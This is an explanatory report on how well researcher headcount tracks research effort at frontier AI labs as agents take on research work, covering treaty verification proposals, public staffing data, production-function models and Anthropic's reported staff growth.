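# Researcher headcount as a measure of AI research effort when AI agents do much of the work

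## What counting researchers is meant to measure

Researcher headcount is the number of people a laboratory employs to do research or to support it directly. Statistical offices and economists have long used it as a rough gauge of how much research a company or a country does, and people who draft international agreements to limit AI development now want to monitor research staff too. Much of the interest is in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish little about how they do research, so an outsider often has only a staff figure to go on. The question is what the outsider can infer about a lab's research effort when that figure rises, falls or stays the same.

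For a long time it was natural to assume that research effort rose and fell roughly with the number of research staff. That assumption is now in doubt because frontier labs hand much of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. An agent can write the code for an experiment, start the run, read the results and try again, but researcher headcount doesn't include it.

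### Effort, output and two ways of counting people

Headcount is an easily observed proxy for research effort, which is hard to observe directly. Research effort is the amount of useful research work that people and AI agents together put in, regardless of what it achieves. Research output is the better algorithms, models and methods that the effort produces.

Headcount is meant to measure research effort. People easily confuse effort with output, and the confusion does harm. A team that spends a year on an idea that fails has put in a great deal of effort and has no output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of fourteen metrics from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that long unproductive spells can come before a breakthrough, and that credit for a joint result is hard to divide among the people who worked on it. Output also depends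 on computing power, data and luck. Headcount should therefore be judged by how well it tracks effort, not by whether it predicts which lab will release the best model. That is hard to do because nobody can measure effort directly.

Researchers can be counted by headcount, which counts each person as one, or by full-time equivalent (FTE), which adds up working time. Someone who spends half the year on research and half on a product counts as half a research FTE. For example, a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 600 do only research and 400 split their time evenly between research and products, has a headcount of 1,000 and a research FTE of 800. If those 400 return to research full time, research time rises by a quarter but headcount stays at 1,000. Headcount's failure to capture such changes does not involve AI and is as old as research statistics.

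Agent hours are the running time of AI agents, counted for comparison with human working time. Adding them to FTE would require a conversion rate, and there is no agreed one. An agent may do a week of human coding in a few hours, or run all night on an approach that fails.

### Who relies on the count

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) sets out how to collect official data on research and development (R&D). Its chapter on personnel divides them into researchers, technicians and other supporting staff. It also separates internal personnel, whom the organisation employs, from external personnel, who contribute from outside. The OECD's *Research and Development Statistics* (2022) give the results in both headcounts and full-time equivalents, by sex, sector and occupation, from 1981 onwards. Researcher numbers are easier to compare between countries such as Korea and Portugal than spending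 is, because they need no correction for exchange rates and wage levels. But all the personnel categories are for people, so an AI agent fits none of them. What a company pays to run agents would appear in the spending figures, if anywhere.

Economists also use headcount to estimate how much progress a given increase in research produces. This requires a growth rate for research inputs, and they usually use staff growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does this for AI. In its baseline, research inputs grow by 0.86 log points a year, a factor of about 2.4, a figure taken directly from two estimates of staff growth at AI labs. The paper divides the growth in AI software efficiency by that number. If each researcher used more and more agents over the period, research effort grew faster than staff, so the divisor is too small and the paper overstates how much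 progress extra effort produces.

Economists have a practical reason to use headcount despite its flaws, because staff numbers are at least available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) breaks the feedback from AI to AI research into three terms, and calls the response of research effort to more capable AI the hardest to measure. It also reports that there is almost no data on what labs spend on inference, the computing used to run a trained model.

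Counting researchers appeals to the parties to a possible AI agreement because people are easier to see than algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI research. Inspectors can question their employers and colleagues.

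Three published proposals make use of this, and they count different things.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. Article IX would have inspectors track the employment status of named researchers who once worked on restricted topics or now work close to them, interview them, and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, as a precedent for tracking employment.

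Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count potential witnesses in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their personnel-based methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work, which all rely on the fact that large groups struggle to keep secrets. They therefore focus on how many people a violation would need, which is typically hundreds for large-scale AI development.

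Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms starts with organisations and researchers likely to break the rules, who would probably have to declare themselves. Inspectors could then oversee monitoring software on their work devices, or have five or more employees from different divisions state that no forbidden research is taking place. Intelligence agencies could search financial records for signs of hiring.

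None of the three uses headcount to measure the amount of research effort. They use people to detect whether research is happening at all. Baker and colleagues and Scher both concede that this works only while research takes many people. Baker and colleagues write that automation could reduce the number of people AI development needs and so weaken their method, although managers and data-centre staff might remain. Scher writes that the set of people worth watching is limited as long as humans are the main drivers of the research, but that once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs only computing power. He adds that AI systems are much harder to detect than researchers, though intensive monitoring of them meets fewer legal objections. He guesses informally that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. An inspector who tried to confirm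 a fall of that size from staff lists alone could be badly wrong.

Chan and colleagues also propose using the number of researchers as an indicator of automation, because a lab may need fewer of them if AI lets a few people do most of the necessary work. A shrinking staff could therefore be modelled as a fall in research input or taken as a hint that agents have taken over some of the work, which would lead to opposite conclusions about effort. Both interpretations might be mistaken, since staff numbers also change with funding, the labour market and strategy. Chan and colleagues also expect that headcount could hold steady or even rise during automation, as long as work that only people can do delays the rest.

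### What an outsider can look up

Chan and colleagues also describe an ideal count, which would give the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team. It would exclude people who build products on top of existing AI systems, as well as business, operations, marketing and legal staff. A company's personnel department could easily compile this count, but an outsider has to piece it together from public information produced for other purposes.

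Company statements are the most direct of these and the least regular. An executive mentions a round number in an interview or a blog post, often without saying whom it includes. Securities filings are more regular, since a company whose shares trade on a US exchange gives its number of employees in its annual report. But that number covers the whole firm, so Alphabet's includes staff in advertising sales and cloud support as well as Google DeepMind. Private companies don't have to publish such a report for investors at large. British companies, including private ones, state their average number of employees in their yearly accounts, but for a foreign company this helps only with counting staff at its British subsidiary.

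Professional profiles include staff at private firms, and Chan and colleagues name LinkedIn as a source outsiders can use for headcount and hiring trends. However, people write their own profiles and update them late, particularly after leaving a job. Several frontier labs give researchers and product engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", so the two can't be told apart by title. A contractor may list the lab, the agency, or neither as their employer. Coverage of Chinese labs is thin, which is a serious gap for anyone considering a treaty between the United States and China.

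Job postings and visa records also miss departures, because they track only arrivals. One advertisement may represent a single vacancy or twenty, and some stay up all year. Labs may not advertise at all for researchers they approach directly or gain by acquiring a start-up. The US Department of Labor publishes the applications that employers file before sponsoring a foreign specialist for an H-1B visa, including job title, place of work and pay. An application may not lead to a hire, and one form can cover several posts. These records also exclude citizens and permanent residents.

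Author lists are the closest thing to a record of who built a particular model. Baker and colleagues counted the names in three technical papers, and Scher and colleagues counted the names listed for six models. One paper was included in both counts.

| Model | People named | "Core contributors" among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 85 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 | no count |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 712 |
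| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 | no count |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 or 559 | 222 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 | no count |
| Qwen3 | 177 | no count |
| Kimi K2 | 168 | no count |

The two figures for Llama 3 come from the same paper and differ by thirty, perhaps because Baker and colleagues left out external collaborators. Larger differences in the table are harder to interpret. Google named more than four times as many people for Gemini as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and some of that difference surely reflects who gets credited. Baker and colleagues warn that the companies do not define contributors consistently, and that the lists probably omit data-centre staff, suppliers and product staff. The GPT-4 paper thanks Microsoft's Azure division for infrastructure work, apparently without naming the people who did it. Each list also covers a whole project rather than a single date, so it includes people who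 have since left and omits those who were already working on the next model.

The six such lists that Scher and colleagues used in the treaty draft add up to 2,708 people. Anthropic and xAI, among others, give too little detail to count, so Scher and colleagues made an allowance for them and estimated a technical staff on the order of 5,000 across the top AI companies. Close to half of the estimated staff are therefore not on any list.

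Contractors are a problem in nearly all these sources. The Frascati Manual has a category for them, external personnel, but public data don't reliably identify who belongs in it. When a lab moves a team of contractors onto its payroll, its headcount jumps even though its research effort hasn't changed.

A source that always counts 60 percent of a lab's researchers still gives the right growth rate. The growth rate becomes unreliable when the source's error changes over time. At a company whose sales are growing quickly, one would expect such a change to come from the split between research and product staff. Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 technical staff to 1,500 while the share in research falls from 60 to 40 percent. The profiles would show 50 percent growth, even though the number of researchers stayed at 600.

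### The assumption behind the count

Suppose now that all these defects were gone and an outsider had a perfect list of researchers. To get from the list to research effort would still take one more step:

research effort = headcount × effort per researcher

Research effort equals headcount times effort per researcher, by definition. Anyone who infers a trend in effort from a trend in headcount therefore assumes that effort per researcher is stable over time, and anyone who ranks labs by headcount assumes that it is similar across labs. Changes in effort per researcher would do no harm if everybody knew their size, because people could correct for them. If headcount grows by 20 percent and effort per researcher by 50 percent, total effort grows by 80 percent, and headcount shows only a quarter of that increase.

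The assumption was never exactly right. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which maps the moves of about 60 prominent people among some 40 organisations, says that the people at these organisations are not interchangeable. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. A lab that loses five of them loses more than five average researchers' worth of effort. But in a staff of hundreds or thousands, such differences partly average out and the mix of talent usually changes slowly, so growth in staff could still be a tolerable guide to growth in effort.

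Agents can change the ratio of effort to headcount much faster, and by different amounts at different labs, depending on how good a lab's models are and how much computing power its own staff can use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power for inference could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using only 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, and the researchers' own work were unchanged, effort per researcher would be 6.7 times what it was without agents. If it were worth a tenth as much, the multiple would be about 1.6 with the same headcount.

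## Theory: when research effort follows headcount

Research effort is headcount times effort per researcher, so even an accurate headcount can fail as a proxy for effort in three ways, which cause problems for different users.

If effort per researcher rises by the same factor at every lab, headcount understates the growth in research effort between years, but it still ranks the labs in any one year as accurately as before.

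Ranking labs by headcount can give the wrong order when effort per researcher differs between them. Suppose one unit of effort is what a researcher does without agents. If a lab called Alder has 1,000 researchers at 1.2 units each, its total is 1,200 units. If another lab, Birch, has 300 researchers at 5 units each, its total is 1,500. Alder has more than three times Birch's headcount but a fifth less research effort.

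Finally, adding or removing people may no longer change effort much. Suppose Birch lets 100 of its 300 researchers go and its agents carry on much as before, so that effort falls only from 1,500 units to 1,450. An analyst who multiplied the old figure of 5 units per researcher by the new headcount of 200 would estimate 1,000 units, which is too low because the ratio changes whenever headcount does. In this situation, limiting staff would also do little to slow AI research.

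The elasticity of effort to headcount is the percentage change in effort when headcount rises by one percent and every other input stays the same. An elasticity of 1 means that effort changes in proportion to headcount, and an elasticity of 0 means that changing headcount has no effect. The elasticity can't be inferred from high effort per researcher. Birch's 5 units per researcher are consistent with losing a third of its effort if a third of its staff left, but also with losing almost none. The size of the loss depends on how the work of people and the work of agents combine.

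### Speeding up part of the work

The simplest account of effort per researcher borrows Amdahl's law from computer engineering, where it gives the gain from speeding up one part of a program. If agents make a share s of a researcher's work k times faster and leave the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the time the whole job now takes as a fraction of the old time. With k = 10 and s = 0.5, the job takes 0.55 of the old time and the speed-up is 1.8. With s = 0.8, it takes 0.28 of the old time and the speed-up is 3.6. Even infinitely fast agents would raise these speed-ups only to 2 and 5, because the researcher still does the remaining work at the old pace. So once agents are fairly fast, giving them more of the work raises the speed-up more than making them faster does.

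The share s is a share of working time before agents arrived, and it is easy to confuse with a share of output. Suppose agents write 80 percent of a lab's code, and writing code used to take a quarter of each researcher's week. Then s is only 0.2. If the agents are nine times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1.2, the figure for Alder. Birch could reach its speed-up of 5 with the same agents by giving them nine tenths of the work. A ranking of labs by headcount can therefore be wrong even when all the labs have equally good models.

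Under Amdahl's law, effort is headcount times the speed-up. If each new recruit gets as much agent time as existing researchers have, a lab that hires 10 percent more researchers gets 10 percent more effort, an elasticity of 1. This holds even though headcount fails for comparisons with the past and may fail for rankings.

### Substitutes and complements

A lab may instead have a fixed amount of agent time that new recruits must share. Economists usually model two inputs of this sort with a constant-elasticity function. Let H be human labour and A agent labour, both in workdays of equal worth, and give them equal weights:

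effort = (½H^ρ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − ρ). *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing economies, explains this formula for AI and workers. If ρ is above zero, people and agents are substitutes, so more of one makes up for less of the other; if it is below zero, they are complements, and each is of little use without the other. As ρ approaches 1, the function becomes a simple sum. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) works through that limit for a whole economy, where each additional unit of AI displaces the same number of workers.

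The elasticity of effort to headcount follows in two steps. Taking logarithms gives ln(effort) = (1/ρ) × ln(½H^ρ + ½A^ρ). Differentiating this with respect to ln H while A stays fixed brings down a factor of ρ, which cancels the 1/ρ in front and leaves H^ρ/(H^ρ + A^ρ). Dividing top and bottom by H^ρ gives

elasticity of effort to headcount = 1/(1 + (A/H)^ρ)

| How people and agents combine | ρ | A/H = 1 | A/H = 19 | A/H = 100 |
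|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Borderline case | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Complements | −1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With 19 workdays of agent labour for each human workday, the elasticity is 0.19 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.95 if ρ is −1. If such a lab halved its staff and kept its agents, it would lose 11 percent of its effort in the first case, where agents substitute for staff, and 49 percent in the second, where they complement them. An outsider who knew exactly how many agent hours a lab uses would therefore still need to know ρ to judge whether headcount is a good proxy for its effort.

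A ratio of 19 is within the range that some people expect. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, predicted that each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. A lab with 5,000 people and agents equivalent to another 95,000 would have a ratio of 19. But adding people and agents into one workforce already assumes that they are perfect substitutes, in which case the elasticity at this ratio is only 0.05.

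Agents that leave headcount intact as a proxy for research effort also add fairly little to that effort. With ρ = −1, the function is Amdahl's law with half the work handed over to agents and k equal to A/H. Going from one agent per researcher to nineteen then multiplies effort by 1.9, and no number of agents could more than double it. With ρ = 0.5, the same increase multiplies effort by 7.2, and the multiple has no upper limit. A lab that reports enormous gains from plentiful agents is therefore more likely to be one where headcount no longer tracks research effort, unless its agents depend on its staff in some other way.

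*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that the elasticities in such models need not be constant, so ρ could change over time. Agents that can only write code may be complements to the people who decide what to test, and later agents that can also make those decisions may be substitutes for them. A lab could move from 0.95 towards 0.19 without changing its staff or its number of agents, and outsiders would not see the change.

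### Agents that need someone to direct them

The elasticities in the table assume that the number of agents stays the same when the number of researchers changes. If instead every agent needs a human to set its task and check its work, and one researcher can direct 19 agents, then a lab that doubles its researchers can double its agents too. Doing so doubles its research effort whatever the value of ρ, because doubling both inputs of the constant-elasticity function doubles the output. Effort is then proportional to headcount, even though agents do most of the work.

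The number of agents can fall anywhere in a wide range between staying fixed and growing in proportion to staff. With ρ = 0.5 and 19 agents per researcher, a one percent rise in staff directly adds 0.19 percent to effort, and a one percent rise in agents adds 0.81 percent. If hiring 10 percent more staff lets a lab run 5 percent more agents, the combined elasticity is 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.59.

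*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) offers a fuller theory of such fixed ratios. In its model, some people manage AI and others do manual work, and each firm needs the two in fixed proportions, so it can't substitute one for the other. Under additional assumptions, the firms together behave like a single constant-elasticity production function for the whole economy, in which the inputs are complements. If this applied to AI research, headcount could measure research effort well within each lab while its current working methods last. Ranking labs by headcount could still give the wrong order, because each lab may have its own ratio of agents to people.

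The ratio of agents to researchers may not stay fixed. Better tools might raise the number of agents one researcher can direct from 19 to 38, which would increase research effort without new staff. A lab might also put agents in charge of other agents, which would further weaken the link between effort and headcount. Hiring adds agents only if the lab has spare chips to run them. Otherwise, new recruits share the existing agents, and the elasticity falls back to the values in the table.

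### When computing power is the limit

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as their agents. If a lab's experiments already use all its chips, another hundred researchers may only lengthen the queue for them. A chip shortage slows research less if researchers can compensate, for instance by designing better experiments or running smaller ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their model uses a constant-elasticity function to combine research computing and "cognitive labor" into effective research effort. Once an AI can fully replace a researcher, they define cognitive labor as the number of human researchers plus the number of copies of that AI the lab can run.

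The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. The method assumes that labs minimise costs. When computing gets one percent cheaper relative to researchers, such a lab raises its computing per researcher by a percentage equal to the elasticity. Computing and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

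With raw computing power as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, meaning experiments on the scale of the lab's largest models, it was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

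The disagreement is over which price of computing to use. Over the decade, wages fell as a share of the labs' research spending. Raw computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so the labs were shifting their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if computing can substitute for researchers. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, the labs were spending a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as one would expect if they couldn't do without it. Which conclusion is right depends on whether researchers need computing power as such or experiments that keep pace with the largest models.

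Better statistics on the same data wouldn't settle this, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research computing came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year, which assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that their estimate for experiments could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include operations and product staff as well as researchers, in proportions that have probably shifted as the labs' sales grew.

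Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason to doubt the version with experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Over the past ten years, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought argues that it didn't.

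The note also works out how far labour could go if computing stayed fixed. With equal weights and a negative ρ, unlimited labour can raise the pace of progress only up to a ceiling:

| ρ between labour and computing | Highest possible pace, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | no limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is most likely for AI research. It argues that those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, far too little to predict the effect of millions of AI researchers, and that more efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought also considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, based on conversations with researchers about what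 they could do with abundant labour.

How well headcount measures research effort depends on which input is scarce. Near the limit set by the scarce input, effort moves almost in proportion to that input and hardly responds to the plentiful ones. Headcount is therefore an excellent proxy when people are scarce and agents and chips are plentiful. If chips are scarce, headcount and agent hours both fail, and a count of chips does better.

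Whitfill and Wu's disagreement over computing matters less once their replacement AI exists. If a lab runs 19 copies of that AI for every researcher, people make up a twentieth of its cognitive labour. A one percent rise in headcount then adds at most 0.05 percent to effort, whether computing is a substitute or a complement. Their data can't show whether any lab is close to that point, because the two assumed that AI did no research work before 2025.

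### Why staff numbers may rise first

One might expect a lab whose agents take over research work to employ fewer researchers. Several theories predict the opposite for a while.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one of them, the worker can spend more time on the rest. For example, suppose a researcher has ten hours for two tasks, choosing an experiment and coding it, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Five hours on each gives a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If an agent does the coding at quality 5, the researcher can spend all ten hours on choosing, and the value doubles to 50. Each researcher is now worth more to the lab, which may want to hire more of them. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks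 depend on each other in this way, the usual indices of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace.

Higher value per worker doesn't guarantee more workers. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans responds to a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if 90 percent of a job is automated, everyone does the other 10 percent. Gans replies that there might just be less work for people to do. Employment grows only if demand is elastic, so that cheaper and better work attracts enough extra customers. A frontier lab racing its rivals probably does want much more research, but it may spend the extra money on chips. Gans also warns that payroll can stay the same while a job's content changes completely, and that firms often redesign jobs after automation. A count of people with a certain title may therefore cover different work from one year to the next.

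Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models the rise and fall in team size and gives it an exact turning point. A laboratory has one leader, whose judgement is in fixed supply, and team members who do the work. AI makes this work cheaper, so the leader takes on more of it, but AI also does a growing share of it in place of members. Team size is the amount of work times the share that members still do. Fourie proves that team size rises at most once and falls at most once.

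The turning point depends on two numbers. One is β, which sets how much extra output the lab gets from extra work. The other is r, the cost of an AI task relative to the same task done by a member. If AI could eventually do every task that members do, the team is largest when the automated share reaches (β − r)/(β(1 − r)). With Fourie's benchmark values of β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, this is about 93 percent. Over the range of values he considers plausible, the median is 91 percent. The benchmark values imply this path, with team members and total work both starting at 1:

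| Share of tasks automated | Team members | Total work carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 93% | 6.5 | 88 |
| 98% | 4.2 | 209 |
| 100% | 0 | 316 |

Until headcount peaks, it rises with research effort but greatly understates the growth. After the peak, headcount falls while research effort keeps growing, so a shrinking team does not mean that research is slowing. The magnitudes in the last column depend heavily on simplifying assumptions. Fourie holds the prices of people and AI constant and does not model a shortage of chips.

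Fourie looked for early signs of these changes and found none. He followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints, testing whether the number of authors per paper grew faster, as AI improved, for researchers whose work involves less physical activity. Through December 2025, the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its sign was opposite to the one predicted for the growth phase. He treats this as a baseline rather than a refutation, because a survey he cites dates the surge in researchers' use of coding agents to late December 2025. That is reasonable, but the result is equally consistent with AI having no effect on team size. The number of authors on a paper is also a rough proxy for the number of employees at a lab.

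He forecasts that team sizes in the most automatable fields will peak around 2028 if researchers eventually adopt AI fully. If adoption levels off between 80 and 100 percent, they peak in only half of his simulations. The test with a set date covers algebra and number theory, as well as theoretical computer science. Artificial intelligence is among the thirty fields he scored but not among the seven where he expects peaks first, so we can infer little from the forecast about when frontier labs might stop growing.

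Limits to parallel work give labs a further reason to keep hiring. Two teams that do the same research achieve hardly more than one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models allow for diminishing returns but still assume that enough researchers could push progress to any speed. Trammell proposes that useful research input is the smaller of the raw amount of research work and the amount that current methods can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers would also need a million tasks that don't overlap.

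Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Cunningham and Shetty of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which an agent improving an algorithm is like a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements worth about a week of a professional's work, but running an agent twice doesn't yield two weeks' worth. Nineteen workdays of agent running time may therefore contain far less than nineteen workdays of useful effort.

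If extra agents mostly repeat each other, a person who thinks differently may contribute more than another thousand copies. Trammell notes that the biases of a model's copies are highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects this weakness to fade as developers learn to make AI teams more varied. He also thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. He cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, as a tool that raises the limit. But at any given moment the limit applies to people too, so a lab that has reached it could keep hiring and get almost no extra effort.

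### If agents become full substitutes

Eth and Davidson (2025) take the opposing case furthest. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up summarises their argument that AI systems, once they fully automate AI research and development, could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains that better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips or train more capable ones. Either way, effective research labour grows as the software improves, and human headcount has no role in the loop.

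The argument has well-known weak points. For simplicity, the version of the loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* leaves out shortages of computing and data. Forethought's earlier report on the explosion set ρ between labour and computing at 0, which is probably a bit too high according to Forethought's note on bottlenecks. The note gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion despite such bottlenecks, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computing within a year on the same hardware. But Whitfill and Cunningham write in a research note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

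But most of that dispute doesn't affect whether headcount measures research effort. A shortage of chips could stop an explosion without making human researchers matter again, since agents would still do the work that the chips allowed. The two sides differ on headcount because they disagree about whether some essential part of research will remain that only people can do. The models otherwise agree surprisingly well. When Fourie sets that human part to zero, the laboratory in his model shrinks to a leader and machines, much as Eth and Davidson's premise would suggest.

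The part of research that needs humans is usually thought to be research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Iyer considers it the main bottleneck for now, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also gives agents' lack of taste as a reason human labour could hold research back. Both describe what agents lack today, which is weak evidence about what they will lack in a few years.

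If agents are plentiful and nearly instantaneous but people must still do some of the work, research effort stays proportional to headcount, so a lab that loses half its researchers loses half its effort. By Amdahl's law, effort per researcher is 10 times the old level when people must do 10 percent of the work and 100 times when they must do 1 percent. Headcount would therefore become worthless for comparisons with earlier years long before effort stopped depending on it. If people then had no work left to do, the elasticity of effort with respect to headcount would fall from 1 to 0. In a real lab it would probably fall more gradually, because agents or chips would run short and researchers would spend more of their time waiting for them.

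Headcount might stay the same even after AI becomes able to do research alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes research that AI could do alone, at the same cost as people, from research that it actually does alone. Slow adoption or regulation could keep researchers employed after a lab no longer needed them.

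## Staff numbers, hiring and job postings at frontier labs

Frontier labs have kept hiring quickly while handing more of their work to agents. According to press reports, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, an increase of 78 percent in nine months. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Both figures cover the whole company, including sales and accounting staff, so neither is a count of researchers.

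Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratories and xAI are parts of larger companies, so the staff totals of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are little help in counting the people who build models. Author lists in technical papers are a partial substitute, but they don't give a growth rate. They range from 168 names for Kimi K2, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, to 1,254 for Google's Gemini. xAI has published too little for even that count.

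Outsiders can learn more about staffing at Anthropic. In October 2026 the company published a study of its own workforce, and ten days later it filed a prospectus for its initial public offering.

### How many people work at Anthropic

Even Anthropic's total headcount is hard to establish from press reports. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reported 3,000 employees in December 2025. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported more than 3,500 in October 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. If Anthropic had tripled in a year to reach 3,500 that October, it would have had fewer than 1,200 employees in October 2025 and is unlikely to have reached 3,000 by December.

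The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), allows a better estimate. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* takes four useful figures from it. Revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the last twelve months, up from $1.4 million the year before. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, up 1,206 percent, so the same months of 2025 brought in about $2.5 billion. Since revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the last quarter of that year accounts for about $2.1 billion. If the twelve months ended in September 2026, revenue over that period was about $35 billion, and

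employees ≈ $35 billion / $6.6 million ≈ 5,300

The same calculation for the previous twelve months gives roughly 1,900 to 2,100 employees, depending on how much of 2024's $386 million in revenue came in the last quarter. Staff therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, close to NDTV's tripling. If Anthropic divided by its average staff over the year, the number at the end of September 2026 would be above 5,300, because the company was growing throughout. An average would also make Shibu's 3,000 more plausible. The Journal's figure was a lower limit, and taking it as the current total would have missed at least a third of the staff.

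### How much of the growth was in technical departments

The workforce study gives a split that the total lacks. Technical departments made up 61 percent of Anthropic's staff and a year later 56 percent, as Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports. Technical hiring still grew in absolute terms, but sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If the company tripled over the same year, every 100 original employees became 300, divided as follows:

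| Staff | A year earlier | After tripling | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 61 | 168 | 2.8 |
| Non-technical | 39 | 132 | 3.4 |
| All | 100 | 300 | 3.0 |

Of the 200 additional people, 93 would be non-technical. Research staff would grow by at most the other 107, because the technical departments also include engineers who build products. If OpenAI's planned 3,500 recruits were split the same way, about 1,900 would be technical, and an unknown share of those would do research.

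Separating researchers from engineers would be partly arbitrary at Anthropic. A July 2025 version of the company's recruitment page, *Join the team*, stated that all its papers had engineers as authors, often as first author. Counting only people with a research background would therefore leave out many who do research.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026), the company gives two reasons for the falling technical share: business functions naturally expand as a company grows, and coding tools now let non-technical employees build their own software. Financial Express reports that one sales representative built a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. Sessions with coding agents among non-technical staff rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 a month in May 2026. If engineers would once have built some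 of this software, the technical share understates how much technical work the company does. However, some of that extra work, such as the sales dashboard, is clearly not research, and the rest may not be either.

### Fewer junior hires in a growing workforce

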